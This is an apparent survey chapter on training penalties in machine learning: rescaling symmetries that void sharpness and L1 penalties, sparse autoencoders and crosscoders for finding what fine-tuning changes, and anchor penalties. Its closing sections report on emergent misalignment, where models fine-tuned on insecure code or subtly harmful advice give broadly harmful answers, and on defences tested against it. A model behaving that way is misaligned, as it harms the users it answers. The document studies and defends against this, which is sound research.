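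### How rescaling changes the curvature

Take the two-weight unit again, now with a target slope of 1 and the loss

L = ½(ab − 1)².

Every point on the curve ab = 1 is a minimum. The Hessian there has rows (b², 1) and (1, a²), and its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b². The unit computes the same function at a = b = 1 as at a = 10 and b = 0.1, but the largest curvature is 2 at the first point and 100.01 at the second.

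Dinh and colleagues prove the general version for ReLU networks. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the weights of two successive layers, then

H(αθ₁, θ₂/α) = D·H(θ₁, θ₂)·D,

where D is a diagonal matrix that multiplies the θ₁ coordinates by 1/α and the θ₂ coordinates by α. Unless the Hessian is zero, a suitable α makes its largest eigenvalue as large as one likes. In deeper networks, rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once. Every minimum therefore has an equivalent that generalises equally well and is much sharper. Another definition of flatness, the volume of the connected region around a minimum where the loss stays nearly constant, fares even worse. They show that this volume is infinite for every minimum with non-zero weights, so it can't rank one above another.

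The theorem about the largest eigenvalue concerns raising the reading by rescaling, but a penalty depends on how far rescaling can lower it. In the example, the largest curvature has the same formula as weight decay, so rebalancing can lower it only to 2ab, which is 2 here and 2k for a unit that fits a slope k.

Normalisation layers remove that floor. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by α divides their curvature by α², so every minimum has an equivalent that is as flat as one likes. The sharpness penalty is then void, but the escape runs in the opposite direction from weight decay, towards longer weights. SAM normally includes weight decay as well, and the combination does express a preference. Suppose all the weights feed normalisation layers, and let C be the largest curvature at a given minimum after rescaling the weights to length 1. For small ρ, the two penalties add up to

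(λ/2)‖w‖² + (ρ²/2)·C/‖w‖²,

whose lowest value over all lengths is ρ√(λC). Lengthening the weights lowers one term and raises the other, so the sum of two void penalties favours functions with a small C.

Dinh and colleagues also show that changing the coordinates of parameter space can make chosen minima flatter or sharper. This gives good reason to distrust comparisons of flatness between different parameterisations, but an optimiser can't exploit such a change, because the developer fixes the coordinates before training starts.

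### Scaling the perturbation by the weights

Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *ASAM*, repair the measure by allowing large weights larger perturbations than small ones. Let T_w be the diagonal matrix with entries |w₁|, |w₂| and so on. Adaptive sharpness is

max L(w + ε) − L(w), taken over all ε with ‖T_w⁻¹ε‖ ≤ ρ.

To see that it is invariant, let A be a diagonal matrix of positive factors that rescales the weights without changing the loss. Then T_{Aw} = A·T_w, so T_{Aw}⁻¹A = T_w⁻¹. Any perturbation of Aw can be written as Aε′. The loss L(Aw + Aε′) equals L(w + ε′), and the constraint becomes ‖T_w⁻¹ε′‖ ≤ ρ, so the maximum is the same as at w.

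In the example, the curvature that matters is now the largest eigenvalue of T_w·H·T_w, which is 2a²b². It equals 2 at (1, 1) and also at (10, 0.1). The training method, adaptive SAM or ASAM, changes only the uphill move, to

ε = ρ·T_w²∇L(w)/‖T_w∇L(w)‖.

The full training objective is not quite invariant, because it keeps ordinary weight decay. In their image experiments, Kwon and colleagues also add 0.01 to each entry of T_w for numerical stability, which affects the invariance for weights of about 0.01 or smaller in size.

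They compared the two measures on networks trained with different batch sizes, learning rates, weight decay and dropout rates. They used Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of networks that two quantities rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Between sharpness and the gap from training to test loss, τ was 0.174 for the plain measure and 0.636 for the adaptive one. The difference was largest when only weight decay varied, with τ at −0.297 for the plain measure and 0.534 for the adaptive one. That fits the scale explanation, since stronger weight decay shrinks the weights and so raises plain curvature even if the function stays the same.

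The gains in training were smaller. A ResNet-50 image classifier reached 75.79 per cent accuracy on ImageNet with SGD, 76.39 with SAM and 76.63 with ASAM. SGD ran for twice as many epochs to make up for SAM's extra gradients. When the researchers corrupted 80 per cent of the training labels on CIFAR-10, a smaller network did better with SAM (69.92 per cent) than with ASAM (67.69 per cent).

### Whether training uses this freedom

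The gradient of the loss has no component along an orbit. For normalised weights this was the rule w·∇L(w) = 0, and *Directions That Don't Drift* (2026) extends it to the orbit of any continuous symmetry of the loss. In a small attention model, the measured component was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, which is rounding error. With very small gradient steps, any steady movement along an orbit must therefore come from the penalty. Large steps, or an optimiser such as Adam, can also cause movement along the orbit.

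SAM does supply a push. Li, Zhang and He (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Scale-Invariant Problems*, study losses that depend on two factors only through their product, as with the LoRA factors A and B. SAM shrinks the difference between the factors' squared norms, which gradient flow on the loss alone preserves. For the two-weight unit, their result means that a² − b² decays at the relative rate

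2ρ|g|/√(a² + b²),

where g is the derivative of the loss with respect to ab. The push disappears at an exact minimum, where g is zero, but noise from sampling batches keeps it going. Li and colleagues indeed found in synthetic problems that noisier data made SAM balance the factors faster. They also saw the imbalance shrink when they fine-tuned the language model RoBERTa-large with LoRA.

When weights are scale-invariant, SAM's steps increase their norm, which lowers the measured sharpness. The gradient at w + ε is orthogonal to w + ε, so its component along w is negative, and a descent step points slightly outwards. To first order in ρ, this adds 2ηρ‖∇L(w)‖ to ‖w‖² at each step with learning rate η, beyond the growth that SGD already causes.

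Kwon and colleagues gave the clearest demonstration, using a unit with the loss |a·ReLU(b) − 0.04|. Starting from (0.2, 0.05), SAM moved towards the balanced point (0.2, 0.2), while ASAM converged to a minimum near its starting point. (The paper says sharpness is "maximized" at the balanced point, which must be a slip for "minimised".) All the minima compute the same function, so their difference in sharpness doesn't affect behaviour. The difference is also small here. Gradient flow on the loss alone would end near (0.25, 0.16), where the loss rises with a slope of 0.297, compared with 0.283 at the balanced point.

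Researchers have seen an optimiser move along these orbits towards lower sharpness in toy problems and in LoRA fine-tuning. None of these papers shows a large model whose sharpness fell mainly through rescaling while its behaviour stayed the same, and none reverses the rescaling to check that the original sharpness returns. Dinh and colleagues constructed their sharp networks mathematically and proved only that rescaling can change sharpness without changing behaviour.

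Li and colleagues consider the rebalancing useful because, among factors with the same product, balanced ones have the lowest bound on gradient noise and are easier to optimise. They built a method that pushes directly towards balance and uses less compute than SAM because it doesn't need a second gradient. They report that it improves test performance for LoRA on RoBERTa, GPT-2 and OPT-1.3B. Rebalancing the factors without changing their product leaves the model's outputs the same, so this penalty must help through its effect on later training steps, much as weight decay does in normalised networks.

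### Symmetries in attention

Adaptive sharpness handles symmetries that multiply individual weights, but not the larger family in attention, where an invertible matrix and its inverse are inserted between the query and key matrices. According to *Hide & Seek* (da Silva, Dangel and Oore, 2025), such symmetries make half the parameters of a standard attention layer redundant when the head is as wide as the hidden state.

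A small example shows why this matters. Suppose each token carries a single number, so that an attention head of width h has one query vector q and one key vector k, and the score depends only on their inner product q·k. Take the loss ½(q·k − 1)². At a minimum, the plain curvature is ‖q‖² + ‖k‖² and the adaptive curvature is

2·(q₁²k₁² + … + q_h²k_h²).

If q = k = (1, 0, …, 0), the plain and adaptive curvatures both equal 2. Rotating both vectors together until all their entries are 1/√h leaves the inner product at 1 and every output unchanged. The plain curvature is still 2, but the adaptive curvature drops to 2/h, or about 0.03 for a head of width 64. Adaptive sharpness is invariant to rescaling but, unlike plain sharpness, changes under rotation. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it can't fall below 2/h, so the penalty still has some effect, but comparing two models by their adaptive sharpness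 could be badly misleading.

Da Silva and colleagues remove the whole family at once. They treat each orbit as a single point in a new space, called a quotient manifold, and measure sharpness there. This requires a way of measuring the length of a perturbation that gives the same answer everywhere on an orbit. They also exclude perturbations along the orbit and follow geodesics, the straightest available paths in the curved space, instead of straight lines. Their geodesic sharpness is the largest rise in loss along paths with an initial speed of at most ρ. For the two-weight example, one can measure lengths by relative changes in a and b. The geodesics then multiply both weights by the same factor, and the sharpness is

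½(e^(√2·ρ) − 1)²

at every point with ab = 1. Attention layers have no such simple formula, so da Silva and colleagues approximate the paths to second order. More than one way of measuring length respects the symmetry, and they tested two.

Da Silva and colleagues define generalisation as the discrepancy between training and test performance, so a negative correlation with sharpness means that the sharper models generalised better. On 50 small linear networks, the rank correlation was −0.83 and −0.86 for the two versions, against −0.68 for adaptive sharpness. On 72 CLIP image models, 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet, it was −0.71 and −0.70, against −0.41. Removing the extra symmetries strengthened the relationship, but if the relationship were causal at all, a developer who penalised this measure would make generalisation worse.

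### Whether invariant sharpness predicts generalisation

Andriushchenko and colleagues had already tested adaptive sharpness on larger models. They looked for a high correlation between sharpness and test error, or at least good results from the flattest models, and found neither.

| Models | Result for adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Correlation with test error near zero or negative |
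| 72 CLIP models (71 fine-tuned on ImageNet) | No useful prediction of ImageNet error; flatter models did worse on shifted data |
| 50 BERT models fine-tuned on MNLI | Correlation with error at most 0.04 |

The BERT models, which learned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, differed only in their random seeds. Their error rates on one set of unusual test sentences ranged from 45 to 95 per cent, but sharpness did not distinguish the models with lower error rates from the others.

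The learning rate could plausibly explain the CLIP result. Larger learning rates tend to lead to flatter minima. In fine-tuning, they also move the model further from the features it learned from a much bigger data set, and those features help on unfamiliar images. Sharpness may therefore reflect the learning rate, and a larger rate helps in some circumstances and does harm in others.

Once a classifier gets every training example right, scaling up its output scores lowers both the cross-entropy loss and adaptive sharpness towards zero without changing the labels it chooses. If only the labels count as behaviour, this changes the measurement but not the behaviour, although it isn't a symmetry because the predicted probabilities change. Andriushchenko and colleagues therefore repeated their tests with normalised scores and reached the same conclusion.

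The attention symmetries that Da Silva and colleagues blame for the poor results on transformers can't be the whole explanation, because ResNets, which have no attention, gave poor results too. In a controlled experiment on CIFAR-10, Andriushchenko and colleagues also trained 200 ResNet-18 networks. Sharpness correlated well with test error among networks trained with the same data augmentation, but across all 200 the correlation was 0.30 with one version of the measure and −0.36 with the other.

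A simpler model, the diagonal linear network, suggests a deeper reason. Its prediction is a weighted sum of the inputs, and each coefficient βᵢ is a product uᵢvᵢ of two weights. With a suitable scaling of the perturbations, average-case adaptive sharpness equals the sum of the |βᵢ|, and worst-case adaptive sharpness equals the largest |βᵢ|. Multiplying uᵢ by a nonzero constant and dividing vᵢ by the same constant changes neither measure. Yet the two can rank the same pair of functions in opposite orders. β = (3, 0, 0, 0) has a lower sum than β = (1, 1, 1, 1), 3 against 4, but a higher maximum, 3 against 1. The sum is the better guide when few inputs matter and the maximum when many do, so the choice between them depends on the data and can't be settled by invariance.

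Researchers are still looking for a better invariant measure. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) proposes one based on how much a perturbation changes the model's output distribution, and reports that it tracks generalisation on MNIST and CIFAR-10. The paper acknowledges that its practical estimator is not exactly invariant, and adaptive sharpness had already done well on small image data sets. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) defines flatness after removing rescalings and permutations of hidden units, and proves theorems that connect it to generalisation. Such theorems don't guarantee that the measure will rank real networks correctly. Andriushchenko and colleagues give the example of the VC dimension, a classical measure of a model's capacity. It appears in generalisation bounds, but its correlation with generalisation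 is typically the opposite of what the bounds suggest.

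## Sparsity penalties in dictionaries of model features

Researchers also use penalties when they train a second, smaller network, most commonly a sparse autoencoder, to describe the hidden states of a language model. The sparse autoencoder is based on the idea that a language model represents concepts as directions in the space of its hidden states, and that it can store more concepts than the space has dimensions because few of them appear at once. It learns a large dictionary of these directions and rebuilds each hidden state from a few of them.

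For a hidden state x, it computes

f = ReLU(W_e·x + b_e) and x̂ = b_d + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

where f_i is the activation of feature i and d_i is that feature's decoder vector. In the basic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + …).

Researchers want few features to be active on any input, because a short list is easier to interpret. The number of active features, known as L0, changes only in jumps, so it has no useful gradient for training. Researchers therefore penalize the sum of the activations, known as L1, instead.

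### Rescaling the decoder vectors

Multiplying d_i by c and dividing feature i's encoder weights and bias by c turns f_i into f_i/c. The product f_i·d_i stays the same, so the reconstruction and the set of active features don't change. With c = 100, an activation of 3 becomes 0.03. Rescaling every feature with a large enough c brings any dictionary's L1 penalty as close to 0 as desired, so the penalty doesn't constrain what the dictionary computes, just as the penalty a² doesn't constrain what the two-weight unit computes.

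As with that unit, gradient descent would lower the reading more and more slowly, and an observer could mistake the decline for growing sparsity.

*Saturating Auto-Encoders* (2013) mentions this ambiguity and avoids it by keeping every decoder vector at length 1. A second fix leaves the lengths free and penalises f_i·‖d_i‖ instead of f_i. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) switched from the first fix to the second. The researchers believed this was the most important change to their training method since the previous year, although they had not tested every change separately.

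The two repairs have the same lowest loss and the same best reconstructions. Rescaling a feature does not change f_i·‖d_i‖, and every active feature has exactly one rescaled version whose decoder vector has length 1, for which f_i·‖d_i‖ equals f_i. Anthropic uses this equivalence to simplify its analysis after training, by dividing each d_i by its length and multiplying the feature's encoder weights and bias by that length.

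Fixing the lengths of the decoder vectors means correcting them after each training step. If the lengths are free, a long vector changes direction more slowly than a short one. The same is true of weights before a normalisation layer.

### The scale of the hidden states

Neither repair fixes the scale of the hidden states themselves. If every hidden state becomes s times larger, a matching reconstruction has s² times the squared error but only s times the penalty. The total is

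s²·(squared error + (λ/s)·penalty),

where both terms in brackets refer to the original scale. Doubling the hidden states therefore halves the effective strength of λ and allows more features to be active. Normalisation layers make the overall size of a hidden state partly arbitrary, so two models could behave alike and still need different values of λ. Anthropic rescales its data to give hidden states with n entries an average length of √n, so that the same λ has a comparable meaning across models.

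With the scale fixed, λ does control sparsity. On a one-layer transformer, raising λ from 2 to 10 reduced the average number of active features from about 100 to 20, while the normalised reconstruction error rose from 3 to 13 per cent. But L1 only approximates the number of active features. Anthropic reports cases where training for twice as long with half as many features changed the error and L1 by less than 1 per cent but lowered the number of active features by 30 per cent. Rescaling can't explain that drop, because this L1 already includes the decoder lengths.

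### Shrinkage

The repaired penalty also makes active features too small. Suppose a feature with a decoder vector of length 1 has to rebuild a component of true size 1, and λ = 0.2. The loss is

(f − 1)² + 0.2f,

and its derivative is zero at f = 0.9. More generally, for a component of true size s, the best activation is s − λ/2 if that is positive and 0 otherwise. The penalty removes components smaller than 0.1, as intended, but it also subtracts 0.1 from all the others. A component of size 0.2 loses half its size.

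This effect is called shrinkage. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) traces it to Tibshirani's 1996 work on L1 penalties in regression. It makes the reconstruction worse, so it is not a measurement freedom, and making the penalty invariant to rescaling doesn't prevent shrinkage. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out that the distorted reconstruction can also lower scores on tests that put it back into the language model.

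*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) measured shrinkage with a test proposed by Gao and colleagues. The test keeps the decoder and each input's set of active features fixed, and adjusts only the sizes of the activations to improve the reconstruction. For an autoencoder trained with an L1 penalty, this closed 91 per cent of the reconstruction gap and raised the activations by nearly a quarter on average. With the TopK method described below, the error also fell, but the average activation did not change. The consistent rise in the L1 autoencoder's activations is better evidence of shrinkage than the lower error, because the calculation above predicts that rise, while refitting can't make the reconstruction worse in any autoencoder.

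### Gated, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders

Newer designs avoid shrinkage by computing which features are active separately from their sizes. For each feature, a gated autoencoder computes a gate value that determines whether the feature is active and a second number that sets its size. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate value.

Penalising the gate values would, on its own, bring back the rescaling problem. A feature is active whenever its gate value is positive, so dividing all gate values by 100 would reduce the penalty without changing which features are active. Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who introduced the design, prevent this with an extra loss term that requires the gate values to reconstruct the hidden state by themselves, through a frozen copy of the decoder. The penalty then shrinks the gate values but not the feature sizes used in the final reconstruction.

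A JumpReLU autoencoder sets activations below a learned threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. Its penalty applies to the number of active features. With a penalty of 0.01 per active feature, the best activation for a component of size 1 is exactly 1, but components smaller than 0.1 still disappear because reconstructing them would reduce the squared error by less than 0.01. Rescaling a feature together with its threshold doesn't change the count, but training needs an approximate gradient because the count has no useful one. Decode Research's *Training SAEs*, the documentation for a software library, describes JumpReLU as state of the art but possibly trickier to train.

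TopK has no sparsity penalty. It keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, so nothing in the loss favours smaller activations. BatchTopK applies the limit to a whole batch, so some inputs can have more than k active features as long as the average is k. Shrinking a feature's activation and lengthening its decoder vector could still drop it from the top k, so the ranking needs decoder vectors of length 1 or has to use f_i·‖d_i‖.

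In a June 2024 update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic researchers found that Gated and TopK autoencoders performed similarly, and that both gave a significantly better trade-off between sparsity and error than the L1 version. In January 2025, Conerly, Cunningham and colleagues described a newer Anthropic set-up for sparse autoencoders with learned thresholds, which they also use for dictionaries that cover two models.

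### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced such a dictionary in what they call a preliminary note. A crosscoder takes the hidden states of two models on the same text, for example a base model and its fine-tuned version. Each feature j has one activation f_j for both models but two decoder vectors, d_base and d_ft. The L1 penalty is the sum over features of

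f_j·(‖d_base‖ + ‖d_ft‖).

Multiplying both vectors by c and dividing f_j by c leaves this penalty unchanged. Researchers can't set both lengths to 1, because the difference between them is what they want to measure. They summarise it as

Δ = ½·(1 + (‖d_ft‖ − ‖d_base‖)/max(‖d_ft‖, ‖d_base‖)).

Δ is 0.5 when the vectors have equal length and 1 when the base model's vector is zero. When Δ is at least 0.9, d_ft is at least five times as long as d_base, and the feature looks as if fine-tuning created it.

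In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that the L1 penalty often produces this appearance when both models contain the concept, and they identified two causes.

The first, complete shrinkage, follows from the earlier calculation. Suppose a concept has size 0.3 in the fine-tuned model and 0.1 in the base model, and λ = 0.2. With f_j fixed at 1, the penalty subtracts 0.1 from each decoder length, leaving 0.2 and 0. Δ is then 1, whereas the true sizes would give about 0.83, which is below the cut-off. The base model still contains the concept, but the concept is now in the part of the hidden state that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct.

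This is so easy because the penalty adds the two lengths. A penalty on their combined length, √(‖d_base‖² + ‖d_ft‖²), would shrink both vectors by about a third in this example and preserve their ratio. Although both penalties are invariant to rescaling, only the penalty on the sum removes the weaker vector.

The second cause, latent decoupling, doesn't reduce reconstruction quality. Suppose a shared feature has activation 2 and two decoder vectors of length 1, one for the base model and one for the fine-tuned model. Its penalty, before multiplying by λ, is 2·(1 + 1) = 4. Two features with activation 2 can replace it, one with only the base vector and the other with only the fine-tuned vector. The reconstructions are identical, and the penalty is still 2·1 + 2·1 = 4. The training loss is therefore the same for both dictionaries, but the Δ that researchers measure changes from 0.5 for the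 shared feature to 0 and 1 for the two that replace it.

The split can save space in the dictionary. If the two models use the same concept in overlapping but different contexts, a clear description needs three features, one for the overlap and one for each model's separate uses. Two features, one for each model, can give the same L1 loss. BatchTopK favours the three-feature version because that version activates one feature in the overlap instead of two.

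### How to detect a misattributed feature

Minder and colleagues test each suspicious feature directly against the models' hidden states with a method they call latent scaling. They take the feature's contribution in the fine-tuned model, f_j·d_ft, and find the multiple β that best fits the base model's hidden states h(x) over many inputs. The solution is

β = Σ f_j(x)·(d_ft·h(x)) / (‖d_ft‖²·Σ f_j(x)²).

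They calculate β for the fine-tuned model in the same way and divide the base value by the fine-tuned one. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the fine-tuned model, and a ratio near 1 means both models contain it about equally. Multiplying d_ft by c and dividing f_j by c leaves both values of β unchanged, so the ratio stays the same. The ratio also doesn't use d_base, so a base vector that training has shrunk to zero can't distort it.

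Two further ratios distinguish the causes. If other features in the dictionary already reconstruct the concept in the base model, fitting f_j·d_ft to the base reconstruction gives a high ratio, which indicates latent decoupling. If the concept is missing from that reconstruction, fitting f_j·d_ft to the reconstruction error gives a high ratio, which indicates complete shrinkage.

They trained an L1 and a BatchTopK crosscoder on the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and its chat version. Each crosscoder had 73,728 features, about 100 of them active at a time. The next table also includes four other pairs of models. In the table, a feature is labelled fine-tuned-only when Δ is at least 0.9, and that label is counted as false when the feature's latent-scaling ratio is also above 0.6.

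| Fine-tuned model | L1: fine-tuned-only | L1: false | BatchTopK: fine-tuned-only | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 134 | 1 (0.7%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 1,210 (49.5%) | 97 | 13 (13.4%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 1,071 (58.1%) | 17 | 2 (11.8%) |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 235 (95.5%) | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 58 (98.3%) | 0 | 0 |

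The L1 crosscoder for Gemma's chat model also contained 109 pairs of features, one assigned to each model, whose decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction. Decoupling would produce such pairs, but about 60 per cent of them were mostly active in different contexts. In those cases, fine-tuning may really have changed when the model uses a concept, without creating a new direction for it.

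### Whether the difference matters for behaviour

Minder and colleagues tested the features' effect on behaviour by adding the features' contributions to the base model's hidden states and running the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They then measured the KL divergence from the chat model's own predictions. Adding all features closed 78 per cent of the gap for the first nine tokens they scored and 59 per cent over full responses, with almost identical results for both crosscoders. The two crosscoders therefore captured about the same amount of the change in behaviour, although their counts of new features were very different.

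They next took the 3,176 features with the highest Δ from each crosscoder. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, adding the half with higher Δ closed 50 per cent of the early gap, while adding the other half closed 6 per cent. In the L1 crosscoder, the half with higher Δ did no better than the other half and sometimes did worse. When they ranked the L1 features by latent scaling instead, the best half nearly matched the best BatchTopK half, so many of the useful features were present in the L1 crosscoder, but ranking by Δ hadn't separated them from the rest.

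The study covers only small models and middle layers. Over full responses, the part of the chat model's hidden states that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct carried at least as much information about the model's behaviour as the part they reconstructed. The method also can't distinguish a new feature from an existing one that fine-tuning made active in different contexts.

### Features that BatchTopK misses

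In the table, BatchTopK has a false rate of 0.0 per cent for the medical and reasoning models, as the paper reports. These rates are meaningless because BatchTopK found no features that either kind of specialised fine-tuning had added, by the usual cut-off for Δ. Some of its features did pass the latent-scaling test. For the medical model, 55 had a ratio below 0.4, compared with 21 from the L1 crosscoder.

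BatchTopK is biased towards shared features. In Minder and colleagues' example, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model beats one that reduces it by 1.0 in a single model. When they chose the top features separately for each model, they got more fine-tuned-only features but no more genuine ones, and decoupling increased. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues report in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that features exclusive to one model tend to be active often and to mix several concepts, so they are hard to interpret.

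In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) counter the bias by reserving part of the dictionary for each model and fixing the other model's decoder vectors there at zero. In a synthetic test with 2,048 known concepts, this method recovered more of the concepts exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but generally with more false positives. They consider the extra false positives worth accepting in safety audits, where missing a feature is worse than checking an extra one.

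In the reserved part, Δ is 0 or 1 by construction, so it is no longer evidence that a feature is exclusive to one model. Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore use a separate test. They train a linear map from one model's hidden states to the other's and use it to translate a feature's decoder vector. They then add the original vector to the first model and the translated vector to the second. If both models behave alike, the feature was not exclusive. Comparing Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3-8B, they found that features from the reserved parts received the top exclusivity score more often than the most one-sided features of a standard crosscoder.

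*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) addresses narrow fine-tuning, where a small change in the hidden states can have a large effect on behaviour. Such a change adds little to the reconstruction error, so the limited places in BatchTopK go to common shared features. The method adds a loss on the difference between the two models' hidden states, and only features outside the shared part of the dictionary can be used to predict that difference. Kassem and colleagues tested it on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to have specific faults or quirks, including broad misbehaviour after training on narrow harmful data. They report finding features that controlled the new behaviour in every setting.

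The added loss also has a scale problem. If fine-tuning lengthens all hidden states by 10 per cent and the next normalisation layer removes the change, the difference between the two models' hidden states still contains a tenth of every shared feature. Minder and colleagues observed longer hidden states in Gemma's chat model. Kassem and colleagues still pick candidate features by relative decoder length, taking the top three for each model. They then add each candidate's decoder vector to the hidden states, or subtract it, and check whether the behaviour changes. A feature that only looks new because of how the dictionary divides up length could be picked as a candidate, but it would have to affect the model's outputs to pass this check.

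## Penalties that keep a model close to its original state

The penalties discussed so far push some quantity towards zero. A developer whose model already behaves well can instead use an anchor, which penalises the model's distance from the original, hoping that fine-tuning will change only what the new examples require. This distance starts at zero and grows if the hidden states shrink, so training can't satisfy the anchor by making everything small, as the two-weight unit did. Training can still get around an anchor in other ways, which depend on how the developer measures distance.

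### Four measures of distance

Let h₀(x) be the original model's hidden state for an input x, and h(x) the fine-tuned model's. The simplest anchor is the squared distance

Σ ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖².

LDIFS, which Mukhoti and colleagues proposed in 2024 to stop models from forgetting concepts, takes this sum over several layers and all token positions.

Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, considered this too strict, because shifting or rescaling all hidden states loses no information. Their method, REPINA, first looks for the map φ that best turns the new hidden states back into the old ones, and penalises only what remains:

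min Σ ‖h₀(x) − φ(h(x))‖², taken over all φ in Φ.

The developer chooses the class of maps Φ in advance. If Φ contains only the identity, this is the squared distance again.

The Safety-Direction Penalty, which Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, measures movement along one direction. If s is a vector of length 1 that points from compliance with harmful requests towards refusal, the penalty is

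((h(x) − h₀(x))·s)²,

averaged over a chosen set of layers. The fourth measure is the KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions, here computed from the full distributions and not estimated from samples.

A small example shows how they differ. Suppose the original hidden state is (3, 4, 0), the first coordinate is the safety direction, and the next layer normalises its input, which makes the safety coordinate 3/5 = 0.6. The table gives the readings for this hidden state when fine-tuning makes the same change on every prompt and Φ contains all linear maps with an offset.

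| Change | Safety coordinate after normalisation | Squared distance | Best-fitted map | Safety direction | Output KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Reverse the first coordinate | −0.6 | 36 | 0 | 36 | above 0 |
| Add 12 to the third coordinate | 0.23 | 144 | 0 | 0 | above 0 |

The first change is harmless, but it raises both the squared distance and the safety penalty. The REPINA penalty is zero in all three rows, although later layers that kept their old weights would process the last two hidden states very differently. Multiplying every hidden state h by an invertible matrix T leaves the minimum over maps unchanged, because ψT⁻¹ gives the same result on Th as ψ gives on h. REPINA therefore does not penalise any change that its class of maps can undo, even if the rest of the model cannot undo it.

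Rescaling the hidden state can also lower the squared distance without changing any output. After the reversal in the second row, shrinking the hidden state to 28 per cent of its length lowers the squared distance from 36 to 23.04, the lowest value any positive scaling factor can give. More generally, the effective penalty of the squared distance equals the value REPINA gives when Φ contains exactly the maps that the rest of the model can cancel.

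Output KL is an invariant penalty, but like the other three measures it covers only the prompts that the developer includes.

### How REPINA compared with simpler anchors

Razdaibiedina and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-large, an older language model mostly used for classifying text, on 13 tasks with five random seeds each. They tested two versions of REPINA, one with the identity map as φ and one with a small two-layer network. The better of the two beat all five baselines on 10 of the 13 tasks.

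Averaged over the 13 tasks, the network version scored 84.4, the identity version 84.0, a penalty on the distance between old and new weights 83.6, and standard fine-tuning 81.2. More than half of the network version's lead over standard fine-tuning comes from one data set, SciTail, where standard fine-tuning scored 71.6 and three of the other baselines scored above 93. Comparing the network and identity versions also can't isolate the benefit of fitting a map, because the identity version measured a layer inside the model and the network version measured the top layer.

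The method was meant to prevent representation collapse, in which fine-tuning squeezes the hidden states into a few dimensions. To test for collapse, the researchers froze each fine-tuned model and trained a new linear layer on the other tasks. The average score was 48.1 with the identity map, 47.1 with the network and 39.4 after standard fine-tuning. These scores are better evidence than the researchers' diversity score, the geometric mean of the five largest eigenvalues of the matrix of inner products between hidden states. The diversity score was 396 with standard fine-tuning and 584 with the identity map, but making every hidden state 21 per cent longer would produce the same increase.

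With 250 to 1,000 training examples, the identity version did better than the network version. Razdaibiedina and colleagues suggest that there was too little data to train the network's extra parameters. The penalty could also have been too permissive. BERT-large's hidden states have 1,024 entries, and a linear map with an offset can in general fit up to 1,025 such states exactly, however fine-tuning has changed them.

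### Squared distance and KL against emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with hidden security flaws, and found that the models also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples produces broadly harmful behaviour.

*In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2026) tests whether anchors prevent emergent misalignment. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model, with LoRA on 5,400 examples of insecure code or of subtly harmful legal, medical or security advice. They computed the KL term on the same examples. They then used GPT-4o-mini to judge the model's answers to 24 general questions and to 30 held-out questions from the training domain. The table gives the percentage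 of misaligned answers.

| Training data | General: no penalty | General: LDIFS | General: KL | Same domain: no penalty | Same domain: LDIFS | Same domain: KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 4.0 | 3.6 | 0.4 | 51.6 | 53.0 | 25.7 |
| Legal | 25.3 | 26.8 | 2.2 | 22.7 | 22.0 | 8.7 |
| Medical | 19.8 | 20.2 | 1.6 | 51.7 | 51.3 | 35.8 |
| Security | 26.3 | 24.4 | 2.0 | 16.8 | 17.7 | 6.6 |

LDIFS had almost no effect. The model probably didn't satisfy the penalty by changing the measurement instead of the behaviour. The adapters left the token embeddings fixed, which makes an exact rescaling of the hidden states hard to reach, and any harmless change made on its own would have raised the penalty. The lack of prompts from outside the training domain can't fully explain the result either, because the model learned the harmful behaviour just as well inside that domain, where LDIFS did apply.

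The penalty was probably too weak. Kaczér and colleagues varied its weight from 0.01 to 1.0, and the results barely changed. A squared penalty does little to resist small movements, and a small movement in the right direction can be enough to change a model's output. The penalty also covered only every fifth layer, which in a 28-layer model leaves the last two or three layers unconstrained. The published tables report behaviour scores but not how far the hidden states moved. Testing larger weights and recording that distance during training would settle whether the penalty was too weak.

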